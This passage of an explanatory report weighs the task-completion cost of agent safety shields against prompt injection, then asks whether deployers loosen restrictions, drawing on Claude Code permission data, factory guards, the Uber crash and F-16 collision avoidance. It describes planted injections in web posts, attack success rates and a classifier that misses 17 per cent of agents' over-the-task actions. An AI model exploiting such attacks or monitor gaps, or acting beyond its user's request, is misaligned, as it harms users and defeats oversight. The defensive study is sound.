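| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 28.0 | 50.3 | 42.5 | 58.4 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 24.3 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 66.1 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 32.8 | 53.2 | 59.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 35.1 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 79.5 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed as many tasks without any approvals as the undefended agent did with unlimited approvals, so the gap had closed even on the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues consider unfair. FIDES was still 15 points behind with the same model and policies, so poor planning, not the rules, caused that part of its loss. Prudentia also asked for only about 7 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with 41 for FIDES and 52 for the undefended agent.

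The undefended agent did not have Prudentia's planning step or worked examples, which may help with more than the policies. Prudentia's completion rate without approvals was still about 7 percentage points below the 80.0 per cent it reached with unlimited approvals.

The extra instructions help only a model that can use them. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES when neither could ask for approval. Prudentia's completion rate rose 30 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the undefended agent did equally well with both models, so the rise probably comes from better planning under the rules.

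Prudentia uses more computation. With GPT-4o, the average banking task cost 0.4 cents for an agent with only labels and policies, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia took two to three times as many turns per task as the agent with only labels and policies. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost or the number of turns. A few extra cents hardly matter if the alternative is a person reading approval requests, but the delay from the extra turns might matter.

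On one benchmark, WASP, the shield raised the completion rate. WASP tests web-browsing agents while attackers plant instructions in posts on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a site for sharing code. With o3-mini on Reddit, the undefended agent completed 25.0 per cent of its tasks and Prudentia completed 58.3 per cent, with no approvals and no successful attacks. The injected text often distracted the undefended agent from its task, while Prudentia's planner never received it. WASP's user tasks suit this design well because the agent only has to comment on a post or vote for it, which it can do without reading what other users wrote.

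### Newer models and longer tasks

The GPT-5 results suggest that the gap is shrinking on short tasks, at least for planners that know the policy, but a newer model does not close it under every design. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a shield in August 2026 with gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. Switching on enforcement lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. On a version that splits each task into several requests, so that the agent has to reuse earlier results, the rate fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent.

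Before the agent calls any tool, SPA's planner writes a complete plan and the shield checks it. If any call could break the policy, the shield rejects the entire plan, and the planner can't try again. The shield stopped about 53 per cent of runs this way, mostly because a plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data.

SPA's check is also coarser than FIDES's. A FIDES policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. SPA combines the labels of everything a call receives, so one untrusted item is enough to block the call. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each item to recover some of the loss.

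Enforcement prevented few attacks in this experiment because writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of them. Four of 949 attacks succeeded without enforcement, and none succeeded with it. In the attacked runs, enforcement reduced task completion from 54.7 to 29.5 per cent, a loss of about 60 completed tasks for each attack prevented. If only one run in a hundred faced an attack, the loss would be about 5,700 tasks per attack prevented, so enforcement would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more damage than losing that many tasks. But the experiment used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who studied the system would probably succeed more often, which would lower this threshold.

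AgentDojo's tasks are also unusually easy to plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 6 of the 97 require an agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. These take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each also contains a helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow to finish the task, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

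The table shows how several defences performed without attacks, and the share of attacks that succeeded in a separate test. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The other rows use GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
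| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison, although two of those models completed more than half without a defense. Its planner fixes the program before seeing any data, so it can't add a step when a web page turns out to require a login. User approvals would probably not help much, because users can approve only calls that the agent proposes.

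Progent and DRIFT adjust their restrictions as the task proceeds. Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools, and by the later steps it had blocked almost everything useful. DRIFT starts from a plan but can allow departures from it. Its completion rate was more than half the undefended agent's, but it let a few attacks through.

Li and colleagues chose slightly older models for this comparison because newer ones had probably seen the standard attacks in training. They report that the defences also performed poorly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

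The tests did not include FIDES or Prudentia, whose planners can read a result and then choose the next step. Both would probably complete some of these tasks. But every task requires the agent to act on an instruction from someone other than the user. Unless the shield labels the source of that instruction as trusted, even a very good planner would often have to ask for approval.

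## Do these costs lead deployers to loosen the restrictions?

The people who deploy an agent can usually also change its shield. If enforcing a policy halves the number of tasks the agent completes, as it did in some of the experiments above, they may prefer to weaken the policy. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens to formally proved shields. Most of the evidence concerns other safety restrictions: approval prompts in a programming agent, guards on factory machines, emergency braking in a test car, and a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground.

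Researchers who build proved shields treat loosening them as a normal design option. The shield that Jansen and colleagues tested on Pac-Man could become less strict when the agent stopped making progress, and Carr and colleagues suggested removing a shield after training.

### Four ways to loosen a restriction

A deployer can loosen the restrictions by accepting more risk, narrowing the safety specification, assuming a less hazardous environment or switching the check off. The table shows an example of each change for the dock robot.

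| Change | On the dock | What the guarantee still covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept more risk | Allow one fall in a hundred runs, which opens route A | Falls stay within the new limit |
| Narrow the specification | Forbid only falls that could hit a person | Falls that wreck just the robot no longer count |
| Assume a kinder environment | Leave slides out of the safety model | No falls, as long as the floor is dry |
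| Switch the check off | Run the robot without a shield | Nothing |

Designers of mobile robots sometimes narrow the specification to cover only collisions where the robot would be at fault. The robot must then have stopped before anything hits it, but it doesn't have to move out of the way of someone who walks into it. This can be a reasonable choice, since a robot in a crowd cannot rule out every collision.

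Assuming a more favorable environment is probably the hardest change for an outsider to notice, because the shield would still be running and its log would show a valid proof for every action. With 6 free cells ahead, assuming that the dock robot never slides raises its highest certified speed from 2 to 3. At speed 3 it needs all 6 cells to stop, so a single slide sends it over the edge.

Some changes of this kind are justified. Adding the roof over route C to the safety model also makes the model less pessimistic, but the change is accurate because the roof exists. It looks the same in the shield's settings as an unjustified change, and only an inspection of the dock would distinguish them.

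### Permission prompts in a programming agent

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and for a long time its default was to ask for approval first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures on how users dealt with these requests:

- Users approved 97 per cent of the permission prompts.
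- 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that bypasses the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.
- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.
- In June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

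Many of the rules in the last group allowed any Python or Node program to run. A program can do almost anything a shell command can, so such a rule nearly disables the check, though a user may think of it as a small exception.

The approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. Most commands are harmless, and a careful user would approve them too. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, so they were not approving everything automatically.

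Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

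Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less often. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, the classifier would still catch twice as many as those users.

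In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most of its plans. The classifier examines the user's request and the agent's next action. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Claude Code also ignores users' very broad permission rules, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.

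Other data from Anthropic provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose the classifier may have been doing different work.

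### Why a looser rule can protect more

A restriction stops a dangerous action only if the rule flags it, the rule is switched on at the time, and nobody waves the action through. If these three things are independent, the share of dangerous actions stopped is

p × q × r,

where p is the share that the rule flags, q is the share of the time that it is on, and r is the share of flagged actions that people then refuse.

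If permission prompts flag every dangerous command, p is 1. With a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, q is 0.75, and if users responded like the testers, r would be 0.136. The prompts would then stop about 10 per cent of dangerous commands. The classifier is a looser rule because it lets most actions through without asking anyone, but it would stop 89 per cent of dangerous commands if users left it on.

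A proved shield has a p of 1 as long as its safety model is right. If nobody can override individual decisions, r is also 1, and the share of dangerous actions stopped equals q. A proved shield that deployers switched off a quarter of the time would stop 75 per cent of dangerous actions, fewer than the classifier does. It would have to be on more than 89 per cent of the time to do better.

The independence assumption could fail in either direction. Some people bypass the prompts because they run the agent on a disposable copy of their system, where it can't do much damage. In that case, q understates the protection. But q overstates the protection if people switch off a check for the jobs that are most awkward and most dangerous.

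Some proved shields, such as CaMeL, let users approve calls that the policy would otherwise block. For those calls, protection depends on the user's attention. Reducing the number of approval requests, as Prudentia does, therefore has value beyond the time it saves.

The classifier itself came from a decision to accept more risk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how each of its two stages performed. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and errs towards blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first flagged, this time with explicit reasoning.

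| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The figures for harmless actions come from 10,000 real actions in the company's own use of the agent. The figures for dangerous actions are imprecise because they come from 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then by these figures adding the second stage avoids about 780 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the action does and on what users would do if the agent blocked one harmless action in twelve. If many of them went back to bypass mode, the stricter version without the second stage would protect them less. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews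 every action carefully, and it advises against replacing careful review with the classifier on high-stakes systems.

### Guards on factory machines

Factories have a much longer record of people disabling safety devices. A machine may have a fence, a door switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door, or a light barrier that detects a hand. Workers can defeat the door switch by fitting a spare part that makes it behave as if the door were closed.

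In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) studied the practice in Germany, collecting general assessments from about 1,000 workplace safety experts and examining about 200 machines in detail. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later report by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), says the study found that people had bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines.

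For that later report, DGUV surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2 per cent of machines in the companies they knew. Workers disabled the safeguard for certain tasks and then restored it on 17.2 per cent of machines, and left it disabled on the other 10 per cent, which also endangers people who don't know it is disabled.

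The earlier figure of over a third is a share of safeguards in metalworking, while the newer figure of 27.2 per cent is a share of machines across many industries, so the drop does not show that the problem has shrunk. In the wood and metal industries, the newer estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines. When DGUV asked about the trend over ten years, 57.3 per cent of respondents thought that defeating safeguards had become less common and 18.5 per cent thought it had become more common. All of these figures are estimates from people who chose to answer a short questionnaire, which DGUV distributed at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and on social media.

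The survey asked which tasks most often lead workers to defeat a safeguard. Respondents could name several:

- Finding and clearing faults: 63.3 per cent
- Setting up and adjusting the machine: 52.1 per cent
- Repairs: 51.1 per cent

In these jobs, a worker needs to see the machine moving or control it precisely, and a closed door gets in the way. A good machine has a special operating mode for such work, for example one that runs slowly with the door open. If the manufacturer hasn't provided one, the worker may be unable to do the job with the safeguard in place. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* names shortcomings in the machine's safety concept as the most common reason for defeating safeguards.

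Reported tampering also varied with the type of safeguard. Of those surveyed, 45.4 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as doors. The figure was 32.1 per cent for fixed guards and 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a hindrance. This fits the idea that people remove the restrictions that hinder them most, although a light barrier may also be harder to defeat than a door switch.

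A quarter of respondents knew of an accident that a defeated safeguard had caused in their own company or one they supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, to defeated safeguards.

The factory evidence suggests that operators might switch off a proved shield to deal with faults, which would remove it in the situations its designers understood least. A shield built from a model of normal operation may certify almost every action the agent needs on an ordinary day but almost none of those it needs when something has gone wrong. Operators would have less reason to switch off a shield with a separate, properly checked maintenance mode.

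### Braking suppressed to avoid false alarms

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the car's software handled emergencies.

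The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that came on very suddenly. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, which also gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

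If the hazard was still there after one second, the car braked as hard as the software allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking could no longer prevent it, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The sequence in Tempe was as follows:

1. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.
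2. At 1.2 seconds, with the car travelling at 43 mph, the software recognised the emergency and began the one-second delay.
3. At 0.2 seconds the delay ended. The software could no longer avoid the collision, so it sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
4. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have lowered the speed at impact to about 18 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With that limit still in place, removing the delay would only have lowered it to somewhat over 30 mph. Several decisions had weakened the emergency response, and undoing just one would have helped much less than undoing them together.

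Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brakes whenever Uber's software was driving, but because of technical difficulties rather than false alarms. The stated reasons were that the two radar systems could interfere with each other and that the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

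The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, which is an extreme case of assuming a less hazardous environment. Uber's operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and the company had trained them for it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the braking delay, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief delay may be reasonable in a system still under development, where errors are to be expected, but objected that Uber had removed layers of protection while relying on one person to notice everything the software missed. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

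Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, so they may have been a smaller problem than it had feared. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, and had improved the software in other ways. False alarms might still have been a nuisance at the original speeds.

### A safeguard that stays out of the way

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a tight turn. Engineers had fitted six warning systems to the F-16 to prevent this, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Air Force Magazine reports that these systems often warned pilots too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

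The replacement, called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System), takes control of the aircraft, rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb. It then hands control back. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list its three design rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
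3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it ranks last in priority. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) also rank preventing needless warnings above recovering the aircraft in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*.

To follow the second rule, the developers had to know when an intervention would annoy a pilot. They had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Lyons and colleagues use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between when pilots pull up and the last moment when a recovery can still succeed. According to Air Force Magazine, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, and the developers set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. An alert pilot will normally have pulled up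 before then.

Auto GCAS resembles a shield that checks a single backup plan. It continually calculates the path of its recovery manoeuvre, compares it with a stored terrain map, and intervenes only when that path is about to meet the ground. Until then, the pilot can fly without restriction. The system can wait this long because the manoeuvre is fast and the developers know precisely how the aircraft will respond. The dock robot's shield has to intervene much earlier relative to the danger because the robot's brakes are weak and the floor may be wet.

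The system has worked well. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Lockheed Martin, one of the developers, credits the system in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service in late 2014. Lyons and colleagues report that it was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past. A stricter system that could prevent all of them would save fewer pilots than this one if it were off during more than 2 per cent of the flights on which it was needed.

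Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so its success depends on whether they accept it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also trusted it because its recovery was the same manoeuvre pilots learn in training, and because two converging arrows on the display showed when it was about to act.

Ordinary squadrons were less convinced at first. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) used interviews to study trust among Air Force F-16 pilots. First-year results in a presentation hosted by the National Academies, based on 142 survey responses and 168 interviews, describe trust as highly variable and "moderate at best". Some units flew with the system off, and some turned it off for formation flights. Many pilots knew little about how it worked,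 and early errors had caused uncertainty. An early rescue greatly raised their trust.

A low rate of needless interventions therefore did not guarantee acceptance. The comparison with the six warning systems is also imperfect because Auto GCAS takes control as well as acting later, and only a system that takes control can save an unconscious pilot. The lives saved are good evidence for the whole design, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from putting nuisance prevention first.

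### Does the cost cause the loosening?

Of these cases, Uber's supports a causal link most directly, because the company itself gave false alarms as its reason for loosening the restrictions. But it is a single case, and the company gave this explanation after a fatal crash.

The Claude Code figures show that people often avoid the prompts, but they don't show why. Anthropic blames fatigue, and reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the classifier because fatigue was making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks. The testers' attention also declined over a session, which supports this explanation. But some users may have chosen bypass mode because they had little to protect.

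In the German survey, companies where superiors tolerated the defeating of safeguards had defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of their machines, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. DGUV takes this as a sign of how much influence managers have. But widespread defeating could also explain why more companies were counted as tolerant. DGUV counted a company as tolerant if a superior had known of at least one case, and a superior is more likely to notice a case when workers defeat the safeguards on more machines. Company size may also explain part of the difference, since small firms had more machines with defeated safeguards and were less likely to consider the problem when buying equipment.

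The experiment in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* comes closer to isolating the effect of false alarms. Air Force pilots flew an F-16 simulator with a missile warning sensor that had one of three false alarm rates. As the rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred a lower level of automation. But even those who trusted it little preferred some automation to switching it off, partly because the task was so difficult and dangerous. The sensor did not restrict the pilots' actions, so the result applies to shields only by analogy, but it suggests that deployers may weaken a conservative shield well before they remove it.

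The pressure in all these cases came from visible interruptions. A shield can also lower return without interrupting anyone. For example, if the dock robot heads for route B on its own, an operator who has never seen the other routes would have no reason to complain. Loosening may therefore depend more on the intervention rate than on lost return. If so, training an agent with a penalty for interventions, as in the drone experiments, would make deployers more likely to keep the shield even if the training did not improve performance. Deployers who compare task completion rates before and after switching a policy on would still notice the loss.

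A proper test would randomly assign similar teams to shields that prevent the same harms but block different numbers of harmless actions, then record which teams weaken their shields and how. Companies that can change a default setting for some of their customers could run this test fairly easily.

### Who bears the cost and who bears the harm

Deployers weigh a shield's cost against the harm they bear themselves, which may be only part of the total. On the dock, the shielded robot on route B and the unshielded one on route A broke even when each fall did damage of 1,900. Suppose a fall does damage of 5,000, mostly to a person standing underneath, and the deployer has to pay only 1,500 of it. Because 1,500 is below the break-even point, the deployer will want to switch the shield off, although the total damage is far above that point. It would keep the shield if liability rules made it pay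 more than 38 per cent of the damage.

Before the crash, Uber stood to gain from smoother driving and from running more cars with fewer operators, while people in the street bore most of the risk. In factories, disabling a guard can help the company meet its production target, but the worker risks the injury. The worker may also be the one who disables it, to get a difficult job done. More than half of the German respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated.

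An F-16 pilot bears both the nuisance of the safety system and the risk of dying without it, and so should have good reason to judge the trade-off carefully. Yet some units flew with the system off. People may underestimate a rare danger or not know what a new system can do, so making deployers pay for the harm would not always be enough to stop them from loosening the restrictions.

Under German law, DGUV explains, a machine that gives workers a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards is unsafe, and companies must not operate it. Makers and operators both have a duty to ensure that their machines are safe. A similar rule for AI agents would treat a shield that blocks too much ordinary work as a defect to be fixed, and the supplier could not simply blame customers for switching it off. It is hard to tell how well the German rule works because the surveys do not measure the same thing over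 time. The estimated share of machines with defeated safeguards is still above a quarter.

Management can also decide how easily users can loosen the restrictions. Organisations that use Claude Code can fix the default mode for all their staff, and Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside server. Users can still take these actions, but only by leaving the classifier's mode or running the command themselves.

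Uber stopped its tests after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor then suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, with two people in each car, Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on, and a safety department separate from the development team. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety report from every company testing such cars and assess whether its safeguards were adequate. These reports were voluntary at the time, and regulators did not have to approve them.
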